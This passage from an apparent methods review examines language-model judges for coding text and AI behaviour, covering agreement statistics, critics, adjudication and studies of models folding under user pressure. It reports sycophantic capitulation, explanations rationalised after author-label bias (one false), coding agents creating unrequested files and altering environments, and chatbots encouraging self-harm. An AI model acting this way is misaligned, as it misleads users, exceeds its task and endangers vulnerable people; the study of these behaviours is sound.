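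It is less clear whether reasons make labels more repeatable. Tang and colleagues also ran each prompt ten times and took the majority score. With the refined prompt, this raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.53 without the reasoning steps and from 0.60 to 0.61 with them. Voting may have helped less with the reasoning steps because the scores varied less between runs, or because the same errors recurred in most runs.

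### A second model that reads the reasons

In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had a second model call check the first model's reasons. The data were 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, discussed how projects had done in a probationary period. GPT-4o judged whether each of six codes applied to each email, one code at a time, and gave a short reason with each yes or no.

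On a test set of 120 emails, F1 was between 0.74 and 1.00, depending on the code. The results on the full set were worse. For each code, one of the researchers audited 60 emails that the model had marked as positive, and between 8% and 53% of these marks were wrong. Some errors went against the code's definition, such as marking *mentor engagement* when an author merely mentioned being a mentor. The others came from coding a debate about a criterion as a judgement about the project. For example, the model could code an argument about whether Apache really had a certain rule as *policy compliance*.

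The second call, which Dunivin and colleagues call the critic, received the code's definition, the email, the first model's reason for its mark and a description of both kinds of mistake. It then confirmed or overturned the mark, and was supposed to overturn it only if no part of the first model's reason held up. Dunivin and colleagues used the critic on the four codes with the most errors.

| Code | Wrong marks in the audit | Share of wrong marks the critic caught | F1 before and after the critic |
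|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 84% | 0.55, then 0.79 |
| Technical and market | 47% | 75% | 0.52, then 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 75% | 0.83, then 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 58% | 0.83, then 0.87 |

For *mentor engagement*, the percentages imply that 32 of the 60 audited marks were wrong. The critic overturned 34 marks, of which 27 were wrong and 7 were right. This raised the share of correct marks from 47% to 81% but removed a quarter of the correct ones. The critic rereads only the emails that the first model marked, so it can't find any that the first model missed. For this reason, Dunivin and colleagues suggest having the first model mark doubtful cases too, at least when a code is rare.

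The written reasons can't be credited with the whole gain. The comparison was between coding with a critic and coding without one, and the critic also took a second look at each email, had a list of known mistakes, and had extra instructions for two codes. Dunivin and colleagues had also tightened the rule for a valid mark after seeing the first model's errors, so the final evaluation judged that model by a rule it had never been given. The list of mistakes came from the same audited emails that were later used to test the critic, which probably inflates its catch rates a little.

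The reasons helped the researcher who did the audit find the passage behind each mark and identify what kind of mistake the model had made. Without the resulting list of mistakes, the critic would have had much less to look for.

### Judges that argue with each other

Kim and Mitchell had two copies of GPT-4o-mini discuss their disagreements, as human coders do. The texts came from four datasets: classroom dialogue, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, interview answers about music, and medical abstracts. For each code, both copies decided whether it was present, absent or undecidable, and justified the decision. When they disagreed, they exchanged arguments for up to three rounds. If they then agreed, they wrote a new rule for similar cases. Both then coded all the texts again with the discussion and the new rules in the prompt.

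Kappa between the two copies was above 0.85 for every code, but their F1 against the reference labels averaged only 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. So the copies must have made many of the same mistakes. A discussion that starts only when the judges disagree can't correct a mistake they both made, however carefully each explains its label.

Coding after the discussions tended to be more accurate when the arguments had been longer and when fewer of them had ended in agreement. Kim and Mitchell think that a hard debate clarifies a code's boundaries. This is possible, but the result is a correlation. Accuracy was also higher when the copies had settled fewer disputes correctly, which is odd if the debates improved the coding. Some exchanges added little because a copy restated an earlier argument in almost the same words.

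Both copies always gave justifications, so this experiment has no label-only version. None of these studies isolates the effect of a written reason, and none reports a finding that label-only coding is unreliable. A cleaner experiment would give one judge the same codebook and responses with three output forms: the label alone, the label followed by a quote and a reason, and the quote and reason followed by the label. Repeating each form several times and comparing the results with human codes would show whether reasons affect accuracy or repeatability, and whether their position matters. Until then, the best guess is that asking for quotes and reasons modestly improves accuracy when the instructions are good and the model would otherwise answer immediately.

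### What people learn from the reasons

The evidence that reasons help researchers check labels consists of examples, but they are convincing. In tests on Donald Trump's tweets, Chew and colleagues used a code for tweets that mention the police. GPT-3.5 did not apply it to a tweet about the Florida Highway Patrol, and the reason it gave was that the patrol "is a specific branch of law enforcement and not a general reference to police." Another line in the codebook could prevent that error. In other cases, the reasons made Chew and colleagues doubt the human codes. For one tweet that might have concerned immigration, the model's label differed from those of both human coders, and its reasoning seemed valid.

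Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, used reasons to find gaps in a definition before the main coding began. They were looking for passages in their interviews with artists that described meaningful relationships built on a shared interest in the arts. GPT-4o gave a claim, the evidence for it, and a warrant, the argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

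Two researchers and the model first coded the same ten segments. The model marked a passage that both researchers had missed, about the speaker's friendship with a school janitor who shared an interest in poetry. After some disagreement, the researchers decided that such friendships should count. In another segment, the model left out two mentors who had bonded over teaching art. Its reason was that a passion for mentoring is different from a passion for art. The researchers decided that this should count too, and changed both their definition and the prompt.

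On 100 new segments, F1 was between 0.82 and 0.83 in three runs. Each time, the model missed 6 of the 51 positive segments and wrongly marked 12 to 14 others as positive. The model's reasons helped Jiang and colleagues sort these false positives. Some were plain errors, such as marking a friendship formed at a summer soccer camp, which had nothing to do with the arts. Others rested on a defensible reading of words like "meaningful", which they took as a sign that the codebook was still vague. They could have learned much of this by rereading every disputed segment, but each was 30 lines long, and the model's evidence pointed them to the relevant lines.

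A persuasive reason can also mislead the person who checks it. Dunivin and colleagues told their auditor to judge each email against the definition alone and to use the model's reason only to find the passage and classify the error. They still say the model's framing may have influenced the auditor's judgement. The same risk applies whenever people check a judge's labels instead of coding from scratch.

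### A stated reason need not be the cause

People sometimes explain a decision with reasons that had little to do with it, and so do language models. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) showed this by changing a detail that should not have mattered. The study used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. Fourteen models compared Queneau's version of a style, in English translation, with one written by an AI model. Each judge picked the version that better matched the style, then explained its choice.

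The judges compared the same two texts twice, once with the correct author labels and once with the labels swapped. The winner changed in 32.5% of 5,846 such comparisons. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because the judges didn't always pick the same winner even when the labels stayed the same. But the AI-written text won 39.9% of the time under its true label and 65.7% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. These figures imply that about 29% of the comparisons switched to the text with the human label and only about 3% switched away from it.

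The judges' explanations changed along with their choices. In an earlier part of the study with 13 models, the judges compared two versions in Cockney dialect. With the correct labels, they chose the AI version 23% of the time and praised the heavy phonetic spelling of the human version. With the labels swapped, they chose the AI version 90% of the time, and one model called the same phonetic spelling "caricatured". Some explanations were false. In an exercise that forbids the letter *e*, GPT-4's text used it nine times, but GPT-4o Mini justified choosing that text by claiming that it never used the letter.

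To see how general this was, Haverals and Martin had three language models code which arguments each explanation used, such as natural voice or fit with the genre. When a judge switched its choice, at least one argument that had supported one option was used to support the other in 96% of cases, compared with about 1% when the judge kept its choice. Someone who read only one of the two explanations would have found an ordinary argument about style and had no reason to suspect that the author's name had determined the choice.

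This is close to a worst case for trusting stated reasons. Literary style leaves a lot of room for argument, and the judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations could not affect the choice. A judge deciding whether a response agrees to a shutdown has less room to rationalise. Asking for the reason first would not remove the problem, though. Haverals and Martin cite earlier research in which a biased prompt changed a model's answer without the bias appearing in the reasoning before it.

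### What a quote can prove

Parikh required a word-for-word quote for every code. A quote is easier to verify than a reason because a program can search the response for it. But finding the quote proves only that the response contains those words, and three problems remain.

A quote can be accurate and still misleading. Suppose a response reads, "I would accept the shutdown only if somebody else finished the report." The judge could quote "I would accept the shutdown" in support of *accepts shutdown*, and a search of the response would find those words. A human checking the quote has to read at least the whole sentence, and sometimes the ones around it.

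Requiring quotes also doesn't help catch codes that the judge misses. If the judge overlooks a threat, it records "no" and gives no quote to check. In studies of rare behaviour, these omissions can matter more than false positives. Finding them requires reading a sample of the responses that the judge coded as negative.

Finally, a relevant quote doesn't show that the judge based its code on those words. It may have chosen the code because of the tone and then found a sentence to fit. A researcher can test this by deleting the quoted sentence and running the judge again. If the code changes, the sentence probably mattered; otherwise, the judge had some other basis, which could be further evidence in the response or a shortcut. Changing an irrelevant feature, as Haverals and Martin did with the authors' names, tests more directly for a particular shortcut, but the researcher has to suspect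 it first.

### Building the label from smaller answers

Pita's remedy depends less on the judge's account of itself. The researcher splits the concept into small yes-or-no questions, the judge answers each one separately and quotes the text that supports the answer, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a code. One of Pita's concepts is *authority*, from a theory that sorts moral concerns into types such as care, loyalty and authority. The rule is

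(D ∧ (A₁ ∨ A₂)) ∨ A₃ ⇒ authority

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". D asks whether the text refers to an authority or to the social order. A₁ asks whether it takes a stance on obedience or order, and A₂ whether it judges the conduct, fitness or legitimacy of somebody in power. A₃ asks whether it takes a position on hierarchy or tradition as a value. A text that merely names a president gets a yes for D and nothing else, so the rule doesn't code it as *authority*.

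With this method, the rule computes the code from the answers, so the researcher can see how the code was reached and trace a wrong code to a particular answer. Each answer is still a label, however, and the quote beside it may not be what caused it. That uncertainty remains, but it concerns simpler questions that a human reader can check more easily.

Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, used the method to examine AMALIA, a publicly funded Portuguese model with 9 billion parameters. The material was a set of online comments that trained coders had labelled for *authority* in English, adapted into European Portuguese. The main test, which Pita registered in advance, used 448 of them. AMALIA coded the comments once with the whole codebook in a single prompt and once through the separate questions and the rule. Pita calls the difference in accuracy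 the recovery gap:

Δ = F1 (single prompt) − F1 (separate questions and rule)

With the single prompt, AMALIA came within six points of open models 8 to 13 times its size, but with the separate questions it performed only about half as well. A larger multilingual model showed no gap between the two methods on the same Portuguese comments. In the original English study, the gap was zero for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.054 for Llama 3.3 70B.

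Pita concludes that only about half of AMALIA's performance can be attributed to the theory, and that the rest probably comes from shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that a small model makes mistakes on the separate questions and the rule compounds them. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. For a comment that merely names an authority, the chance of a false yes through D and either A₁ or A₂ is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.171. Including false yeses on A₃, the rule would wrongly code 1 − 0.829 × 0.9, or about 25%, of such comments as *authority*. The same model might do better with a single prompt, without using any shortcut, because it makes one decision instead of four.

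The larger model's result fits both explanations, since a stronger model should rely less on shortcuts and also make fewer mistakes on the small questions. As Pita acknowledges, a gap of zero shows that the model can reach the codes through the theory's own questions, but it doesn't show that the model does so when it reads the whole codebook at once. To separate shortcuts from accumulated mistakes, the researcher would need human coders to answer the small questions too, and could then see which ones the model gets wrong.

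## What does one overall label hide in studies of model behaviour?

A researcher who splits a concept into smaller questions, as Pita did, can see how a judge reached a code. Recording several features of a response can also change what a study finds about models. Suppose two chatbots refuse to write a false doctor's note. One sympathises with the user and suggests talking to the employer, while the other says only that its rules forbid it. A single code for refusal would not record this difference.

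Parikh's study of 60 models is well suited to testing how much this matters, because the same judges used the same codebook to assign both a coarse label (HELD or FOLDED) and more detailed codes (the 17 manner codes).

### Four turns of pressure

There are nine scenes of three kinds. For each one, Parikh wrote the user's four messages in advance and sent them to every model regardless of its replies.

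| What the user wants | Scenes used to build the codebook | Scenes added later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with something false | 5 × 9 is 54 | water boils at 100 degrees everywhere |
| A document the model should not write | a doctor's note for a sick day the user did not take | a reference letter signed in a former manager's name; five invented customer reviews; a methods paragraph that leaves out three of eight study sites |
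| Encouragement for a bad plan | quitting a job to day-trade | leaving nursing school in the last semester; signing a five-year shop lease |

Before running any model, Parikh wrote down the position a model should keep in each scene. A conversation is labelled HELD if the model keeps that position throughout, and FOLDED if the model abandons it in a single reply, even if it returns to it later. Taking back a warning counts as abandoning the position. These are Parikh's own norms, so FOLDED doesn't mean that the model behaved badly.

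The models came from 13 companies, and each model went through every scene twice. Parikh chose the later scenes by testing eight candidates on 11 models and dropping the two on which the models hardly differed. This makes the scenes good at revealing differences between models, but it also means the overall fold rates, 22% on the original scenes and 34% on the later ones, don't estimate how often models give in to ordinary users.

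### One revision, then a freeze

Parikh had all six judges apply the first version of the codebook to every conversation. To find ambiguous definitions, Parikh compared the judges' labels with the author's own, one code at a time. A separate pass collected passages that no code covered. Parikh then revised the codebook by dropping one code, splitting another in two, tightening the weakest definition and renaming several codes.

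The wording stayed fixed after that. Parikh tried a further revision but rejected it because it made the judges agree more with one another without bringing them closer to any of the human coders. A researcher who looked only at agreement between judges would have counted the revision as an improvement.

Freezing the codebook also made the later scenes a fairer test. Parikh wrote them after the freeze and registered the predictions in advance, so nobody could adjust a definition to fit the new conversations.

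### Outcome and manner

On the 198 reference conversations, the judges' HELD and FOLDED labels matched Parikh's with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, depending on the judge. When the same judges used a simpler set of marker rules, written before the codebook, kappa was 0.68 to 0.81. The codebook's definitions evidently helped, but Parikh wrote both the definitions and the reference labels, so part of the gain may come from the judges learning one person's reading of the conversations.

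The manner codes were harder for both the people and the judges. On the 50 conversations that Parikh and the two student assistants all coded, their alpha was only 0.46, while the six judges' alpha was 0.66. The students had prepared for about 45 minutes with a worked example. The judges agreed with each other more than the people did, but they could have been making the same mistakes.

The figures for outcome and manner aren't directly comparable, because one set measures agreement with Parikh and the other measures agreement within a group. A closer comparison is how well Parikh's first labels for manner matched the judges' majority. Across the 17 codes, the median kappa with that majority was 0.72 for Parikh, 0.65 for one student and 0.55 for the other. So even Parikh, who wrote the codebook, agreed with the judges less on manner than on outcome. Agreement also varied widely between codes,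 which the medians don't show.

| Manner code | Kappa with judges: Parikh | First student | Second student | Conversations the judges marked, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded and conceded | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Held and defended the fact | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 13 |
| Held and offered an alternative | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 18 |
| Held and named the user's feeling | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 22 |
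| Held and warned | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 15 |
| Held and cited itself | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 8 |
| Held and explained | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 3 |

All three people agreed closely with the judges about when a model had conceded. They differed much more about warnings, probably because a mild caution can be read as either a warning or ordinary advice. The second student never used the code for a model that cites its own nature or rules, though longer training might have fixed that. The figures for *held and explained* are the least certain, since the judges marked it in only three conversations.

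### What adjudication did to the numbers

Parikh next applied one written set of rules to the disagreements between people and judges, accepting 113 marks and ruling out 73. Alpha among the three human sets rose from 0.46 to 0.79. The higher figure mostly measures Parikh's own consistency, because Parikh alone had corrected all three sets.

The judges' majority labels agreed with Parikh's adjudicated labels at 0.83 overall, but kappa for single codes ranged from 0.21 for *held and explained* to 0.87 for *held and warned*. Before adjudication, kappa for *held and warned* was 0.34. The codes behind the study's main claims about vendors had kappas between 0.80 and 0.87, except for self-citation, which had 0.54.

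As Parikh acknowledges, the 0.83 is partly circular. Of the 113 marks Parikh accepted, 112 already had the support of at least three judges, enough for the code to count as present. The reference labels therefore moved towards the judges' majority before Parikh used them to assess that majority.

The judges may still have been right about marks that Parikh had missed. Parikh adjudicated the author's own set before the second person started coding, and that person never saw the judges' marks. Adjudication added the most marks to two codes, naming feelings and warning. Parikh's kappa with the second coder rose from 0.33 to 0.83 on naming feelings and from 0.26 to 0.80 on warning, so an independent reader had marked much of what the judges marked. This is good evidence for those two codes, but it comes from one reader and doesn't extend to the other 15.

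Adjudication also reversed the result of the Alternative Annotator Test, a test of whether a judge represents the remaining human coders about as well as the person left out. With the original human labels and a margin of 0.1, four of the six judges passed against all three people. With the adjudicated labels, no single judge passed, and the judges' majority passed against two of the three people. The judges' labels hadn't changed, but the three sets of human labels had become more alike, so each person represented the other two better and was harder for a judge to match. Neither version is an ideal standard, because the original labels were inconsistent and the adjudicated ones had all gone through the same adjudication.

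### Two very different folds

In the doctor's note scene, 94% of folds came in the first reply. In these cases, the model wrote the false note when the user asked for it, before the user had applied any pressure.

In the nursing school scene, by contrast, GPT-6 Sol warned the user twice about giving up a degree one semester before the end for an online shop that had made $2,000 in a month. When the user asked it to just be happy for them, it replied that it was happy and apologised for dwelling on the risks, but it made no false statements and never called leaving school a good idea. Despite this difference, both conversations count as FOLDED under Parikh's rule.

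Models folded in 83% of the conversations about nursing school, but in most of those folds they only took back their warning and did not endorse dropping out. The HELD and FOLDED labels don't distinguish between the two, so Parikh had three coders reread the folds in the three scenes about bad plans. The model had only taken back its warning in 87% of the folds about nursing school and 86% of those about day-trading. For the shop lease the figure was 40%, so most of those folds were endorsements.

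The coarse label was good enough for a different question, whether more capable models fold less. Fold rates had a rank correlation of −0.64 with a public index of model capability on the original scenes, and −0.69 on the later ones. When Parikh counted only endorsements as folds on the scenes about bad plans, both correlations were −0.67. (Newer models also tend to be more capable, so the data can't show which of the two matters.)

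### Companies differ mainly in manner

Parikh compared companies using η², the share of the variation in models' rates that lies between companies rather than within them. When Parikh shuffled the company names among the models, chance alone produced an average η² of about 0.16, and a value above about 0.27 in one shuffle in 20.

On the original scenes, η² for the fold rate was 0.27, which wasn't statistically significant. For six of the 17 manner codes it was between 0.43 and 0.59, and all six results remained significant after correction for testing 17 codes. OpenAI's and Google's models had similar overall fold rates, at 30% and 25% of conversations, but their manner was quite different, as these rates from the original scenes show.

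| Manner code | Average of all models | Companies that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Held and named the user's feeling | 41% | Anthropic 77%, OpenAI 28% |
| Held and warned | 38% | Anthropic 63%, OpenAI 16% |
| Held and offered an alternative | 45% | Anthropic 63% |
| Held and cited itself | 12% | Google 37%, OpenAI 2% |
| Folded and produced the document | 5% | Meta 29% |

On the later scenes, four of the six codes again differed significantly between companies: naming feelings, warning while holding, warning while folding and offering an alternative. But this time the fold rate differed too, from 7% for Anthropic to 58% for Meta (η² = 0.44). Much of that difference came from the nursing school scene, and without it η² was 0.30. So the claim that companies differ only in manner would be too strong.

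Manner codes can also repeat information that the overall label already contains. A model can only receive *held and offered an alternative* if it held, so a company whose models hold more often has more chances to receive the code. When Parikh counted only the conversations in which models held, η² for this code on the later scenes fell from 0.39 to 0.08. The difference between companies had come almost entirely from how often their models held rather than how they did it. The differences in naming feelings and in warning shrank but remained significant. A researcher with several codes per response has to check for such overlaps before treating each code as a separate finding.

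The company comparison could also be an artefact of the judges, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each supplied two of them. Parikh recalculated the results with one company's judges removed at a time. Without Anthropic's judges, η² for naming feelings fell from 0.59 to 0.57. Without Google's, η² for self-citation fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

The self-citation code most needs such checks, because in the 50 test conversations one person marked it twice, another six times and the third not at all. A text search for phrases in which a model refers to itself, with no judge involved, ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.75). On the later scenes, however, the difference between companies was significant only when Parikh limited the analysis to scenes that asked for an improper document. A fine-grained finding based on an unreliable code can be right, but it needs outside support like this,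 and here the support is mixed.

### Apologies that change nothing

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, examined how models respond to a single challenge from a user. They tested 14 models with 2,310 scripted challenges, such as "That's completely false" in response to an answer about history or medicine. They coded four aspects of each reply, and recorded separately whether it contained an apology, instead of using one label for whether the model stood firm.

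A single label can hide a mismatch between a reply's tone and its claim. One model said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, then replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." A coder who records only whether the claim changed will miss the conceding tone, and one who records only the tone will wrongly conclude that the model changed its answer.

A third of all replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. Among replies without an apology, 68% kept it, so an apology is a weak sign of whether the model has changed its answer.

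The judge was Llama 3.3 70B. One expert coded 320 of the replies, and a second expert independently coded 100 of those 320. The table shows kappa for each part of the scheme.

| What the coders recorded | Judge and first expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit apology, yes or no | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Whose authority the reply relies on: the model's, an outside expert's or the user's | 0.78 | 0.56 |
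| Whether the reply validates the user, stays neutral or pushes back | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Kind of support: none, reasoning, a general appeal to authority or a named source | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| What happened to the claim: maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| The same, merged into kept or dropped | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Agreement about the claim improved when Alnasser and colleagues merged four categories into two. Most of the disagreement was about whether a softened claim still counts as the same claim. The finding about apologies doesn't depend much on that distinction, because counting modified claims as kept can only raise the share of apologies that come with a kept claim.

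Alnasser and colleagues infer that the distinction between the four categories is itself hard, because the judge agreed with an expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But when both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 45% of the time. If ambiguous replies were the only problem, the judge should have done best on these. It must also have drawn the line between *maintained* and *modified* in a different place from both experts. After the merger, the judge matched the experts' shared label 85% of the time.

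The choice of judge also affected agreement on particular codes. GPT-5.4-mini had the same average kappa as Llama across the four aspects, 0.67, but scored only 0.40 on the claim and did better than Llama on tone and support. An average over several codes can therefore hide differences between judges on individual codes.

### Which details are easy to agree on?

The apology code records a fine detail, yet it was the most reliable part of the scheme. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) found a similar contrast between two details of the same responses. They gave 17 models impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each model had refused, given a sound answer or hallucinated by writing code based on something that isn't real.

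The judge matched the human labels for this outcome on 94% of 138 responses, with a kappa of 0.91. The labellers had rechecked every case where they and the judge differed, which may have raised agreement a little.

The judge also sorted each hallucination into one of four types according to how the model had behaved. In a *confident fabrication*, the model gives no caveat. In *hedged compliance*, it notes that the package may not exist but uses it anyway. In *task substitution*, it solves a different problem without saying so. *Degenerate output* covers placeholders and missing answers. The judge and the human labels agreed on the type for only 67% of 42 responses. If both used the four types in the same proportions as the judge did across the whole study, they would agree about 49% of the time by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.35.

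A second detail was where the hallucination would come to light. The code might fail to parse, parse but call something that doesn't exist, or run despite a false claim in a comment or explanation. A blind check of this detail in 30 responses gave 29 matches and a kappa of 0.95. Under the rule, the coder looks for the earliest point at which a programmer's tools would catch the problem, which is more definite than deciding whether a model has hedged enough or drifted far enough from the task, since those are matters of degree.

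The detail about behaviour is less reliable but may be more interesting for safety. Dasu and colleagues found that 66% of hallucinations were confident fabrications and 19% were hedged. The hedged share was 4% for the two oldest models and 29% for the three models that hallucinated least. A hedge such as "this package may not exist" gives the user a reason to check that a confident answer doesn't, but a plain hallucination rate counts both alike. Because agreement was low, Dasu and colleagues treat their results on behaviour as indicative only.

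### When the overall label is the hard one

A broad label isn't always easier to apply. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured 11 kinds of misbehaviour in coding agents, programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. Software could check for seven without a judge by comparing the files before and after, for example to see whether an agent had deleted something. A model judged the other four from the agent's activity log.

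Three annotators labelled 200 runs, and the majority label served as the reference. Do and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and it agreed with the reference as follows:

| What the judge decided | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Did the agent fail to read the files it needed, or read others without need? | 96.5% |
| Did it use excessive computing resources? | 93.5% |
| Did it change the computing environment without need? | 92.5% |
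| Did it miss the objective of the task? | 72.0% |

Two other judges did no better on the last question, with 68.5% and 70.5%. According to Do and colleagues, answering it requires following every action in a long log and working out whether the combined result meets the requirements. The narrower questions are about particular events. Choosing between HELD and FOLDED was easier because Parikh had reduced each scene to one stated position in a four-turn conversation.

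These are raw percentages, so the contrast may be partly due to some labels being rare. For the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, agreement could be high even if many cases were missed.

When Do and colleagues asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to execute or test a function, the judge found that it missed the objective in only 0.5% of cases. But it created files nobody had requested in 79% of cases and, according to the judge, changed the environment unnecessarily in 28%. An overall verdict on the task would have hidden these side effects. The count of new files came from comparing files directly, so the judge's errors can't explain it.

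### Long lists of codes

Some schemes need several inferences from a single passage, and judges can disagree so much on these that the codes are unusable. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it is to do things such as pay a bribe or evade tax. The rating does not show how the model reasoned, so judges also coded responses on nine further dimensions, including loyalty, moral purity and the style of reasoning.

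In the first of two studies, Claude and GPT-4o coded 34,560 responses. Powdthavee had set a minimum kappa of 0.70 in advance, and none of the nine dimensions reached it. Loyalty came closest at 0.649, style of reasoning scored 0.413, and moral purity scored 0.008, no better than chance. Moral purity may seldom come up in dilemmas about bribes and taxes, which would lower its kappa, but that can't explain why the other eight dimensions also fell short.

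The second study added Gemini as a third judge. The judges sorted the style of reasoning into five categories, ranging from abstract philosophy to a diagnosis of failing institutions. Their agreement was 0.492 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders. Powdthavee therefore dropped the planned test of whether models reason differently across languages and reported what remained as exploratory. The numerical ratings were unaffected because a program could extract them without interpreting the explanation. Neither study used human coders, so it is unclear whether people could have applied the nine dimensions any better.

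In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained better agreement with an even longer list of codes. They studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm from using them. A single label such as *delusional conversation* would not have distinguished the logs, since every one showed signs of delusion. The researchers started with 53 codes and cut them to 28 over three rounds of coding and revision. Each code describes something a single message does, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing romantic interest.

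Moore and colleagues had three people code each of 560 test messages, and the coders reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.613. This was higher than the alpha of 0.46 among Parikh's coders, although the materials differ and the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Moore's coders were all on the research team and knew the codebook well, whereas Parikh's students had less than an hour of training. Lack of practice may therefore explain some of the difficulty with fine codes.

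The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had to give a reason and quotes before scoring each match from 0 to 10. Its kappa with the human majority was 0.566, but half the test messages came from those the judge had already flagged. On the other half, chosen at random, kappa was 0.448. In that half, the judge found a code present 49 times, and the human majority agreed with 19 of these. The majority found a code present 25 times in all, so the judge applied the codes about twice as often, despite having to give reasons and quotes.

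For the two most sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every message the judge had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and 82 of 133 as expressing violent thoughts towards others. This check removed the false alarms but couldn't recover messages the judge had missed.

The researchers used separate codes for the chatbot's replies. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. The percentages total more than 100 because a chatbot could do more than one of these things. A single label of appropriate or inappropriate would have forced the judge to decide whether sympathy without any referral is good enough, and readers would not have learned how often that question arose.

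### How much detail is worth recording?

Finer codes reveal more about how models behave, but they are often harder to apply consistently. Consistency drops only a little when a code refers to something definite in the text, such as an apology or a call to a function that doesn't exist. It drops more when coders must decide how far a claim has softened or whether a caution amounts to a warning. A broad label can also be hard to apply consistently if it requires judging a long sequence of actions.

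Detailed categories are useful in practice because a researcher can merge them later but can't split broad ones without coding the responses again. Merging can't lower raw agreement, because two coders who chose the same narrow category will also agree on the broad one. Kappa may not rise, since chance agreement also increases, but it did for Alnasser and colleagues. They could report results for the broad categories where agreement on the narrow ones was weak, and still keep the rest of the scheme.

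The main drawback of using separate codes is that each one needs its own check. Moore and colleagues tested 560 messages, but that was only 20 for each of the 28 codes, ten flagged by the judge and ten chosen at random. Parikh's 50 conversations included only two in which the judges found a model giving a warning while it gave in, too few to estimate agreement on that code. Yet this was one of the six codes that differed between companies. A study with one overall label can use all its human coding to check that label.

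Models don't seem able to predict which codes people will apply consistently. Two models read Parikh's 40 conversations without seeing any human codes and proposed their own categories for manner. One found 15 of the 17 human categories, and the other, which had a one-sentence description of the study, found all 17 among 34 proposals. But when three other models ranked the finished codes by how consistently two readers would apply them, their combined ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the agreement Parikh observed, which could easily be chance. The codes that gave one person trouble were often not the ones that troubled another, so the observed agreement was itself a noisy measure. For now, the only way to find out whether people will apply a fine-grained code consistently is to have several of them try it on a sample.

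## When a judge and a human coder disagree, which is right?

Suppose a judge codes the answer about the unfinished report as *accepts shutdown*, and a human coder codes it as *resists shutdown*. Either may have made a mistake, or the codebook may be unclear enough that a careful reader could defend either code.

An agreement score doesn't show which coder is right. Suppose a judge and a human coder differ on 20 of 100 responses. Raw agreement is 80% whether the judge was wrong all 20 times, the human was wrong all 20 times, or both codes were defensible every time. Kappa and alpha don't distinguish these cases either, because they are calculated only from the two sets of labels. Most studies assume that the human labels are correct, so they count every disagreement as an error by the judge. If both coders make the same mistake, it counts as agreement.

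### A blind comparison of people and models

One way to find out who was right is to ask another reader who doesn't know where the codes came from. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, did this with 2,560 messages from teachers and other educators using an AI tool. Their codebook had 72 codes, such as grading or planning a lesson. Each message could have several codes and had about two on average.

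Three human coders with backgrounds in education trained together for three rounds, recorded their decisions on borderline cases, and wrote the definitions that the models later received. On the roughly 285 messages that all three coded, their average Jaccard similarity was 0.52. Between people and the five models it was only 0.30, so by the usual standard the models did clearly worse. Random variation in the models' coding can't explain the gap, because four of the models coded the messages twice and repeated their own codes with a kappa of at least 0.87.

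The expert who compared the codes had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools, but had taken no part in the coding. The expert judged 855 pairs of code sets, each shown in random order with the message it described, and could prefer either set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert had a preference in 515 of these, choosing the human codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's codes 250 times (48.5%). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.537).

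An expert who chose at random would also have produced an even split, but the results for individual models make that unlikely.

| Model | Jaccard similarity with human coders | Comparisons won against human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

A chi-squared test on the counts behind these percentages gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the expert was probably responding to real differences between the models. The overall tie therefore depends on which models were included. Claude Opus and Gemini together won 58% of their comparisons, while GPT-4o and Claude Haiku together won 39%.

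The table also shows that agreement with people was of some use as a measure of quality, since the two models that agreed least with the human coders were the two that the expert liked least. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the gap between 0.30 and 0.52 that even the best models coded worse than people.

Liu and colleagues also ranked the three people and five models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each coder a score s and estimates the chance that one coder's work is preferred to another's:

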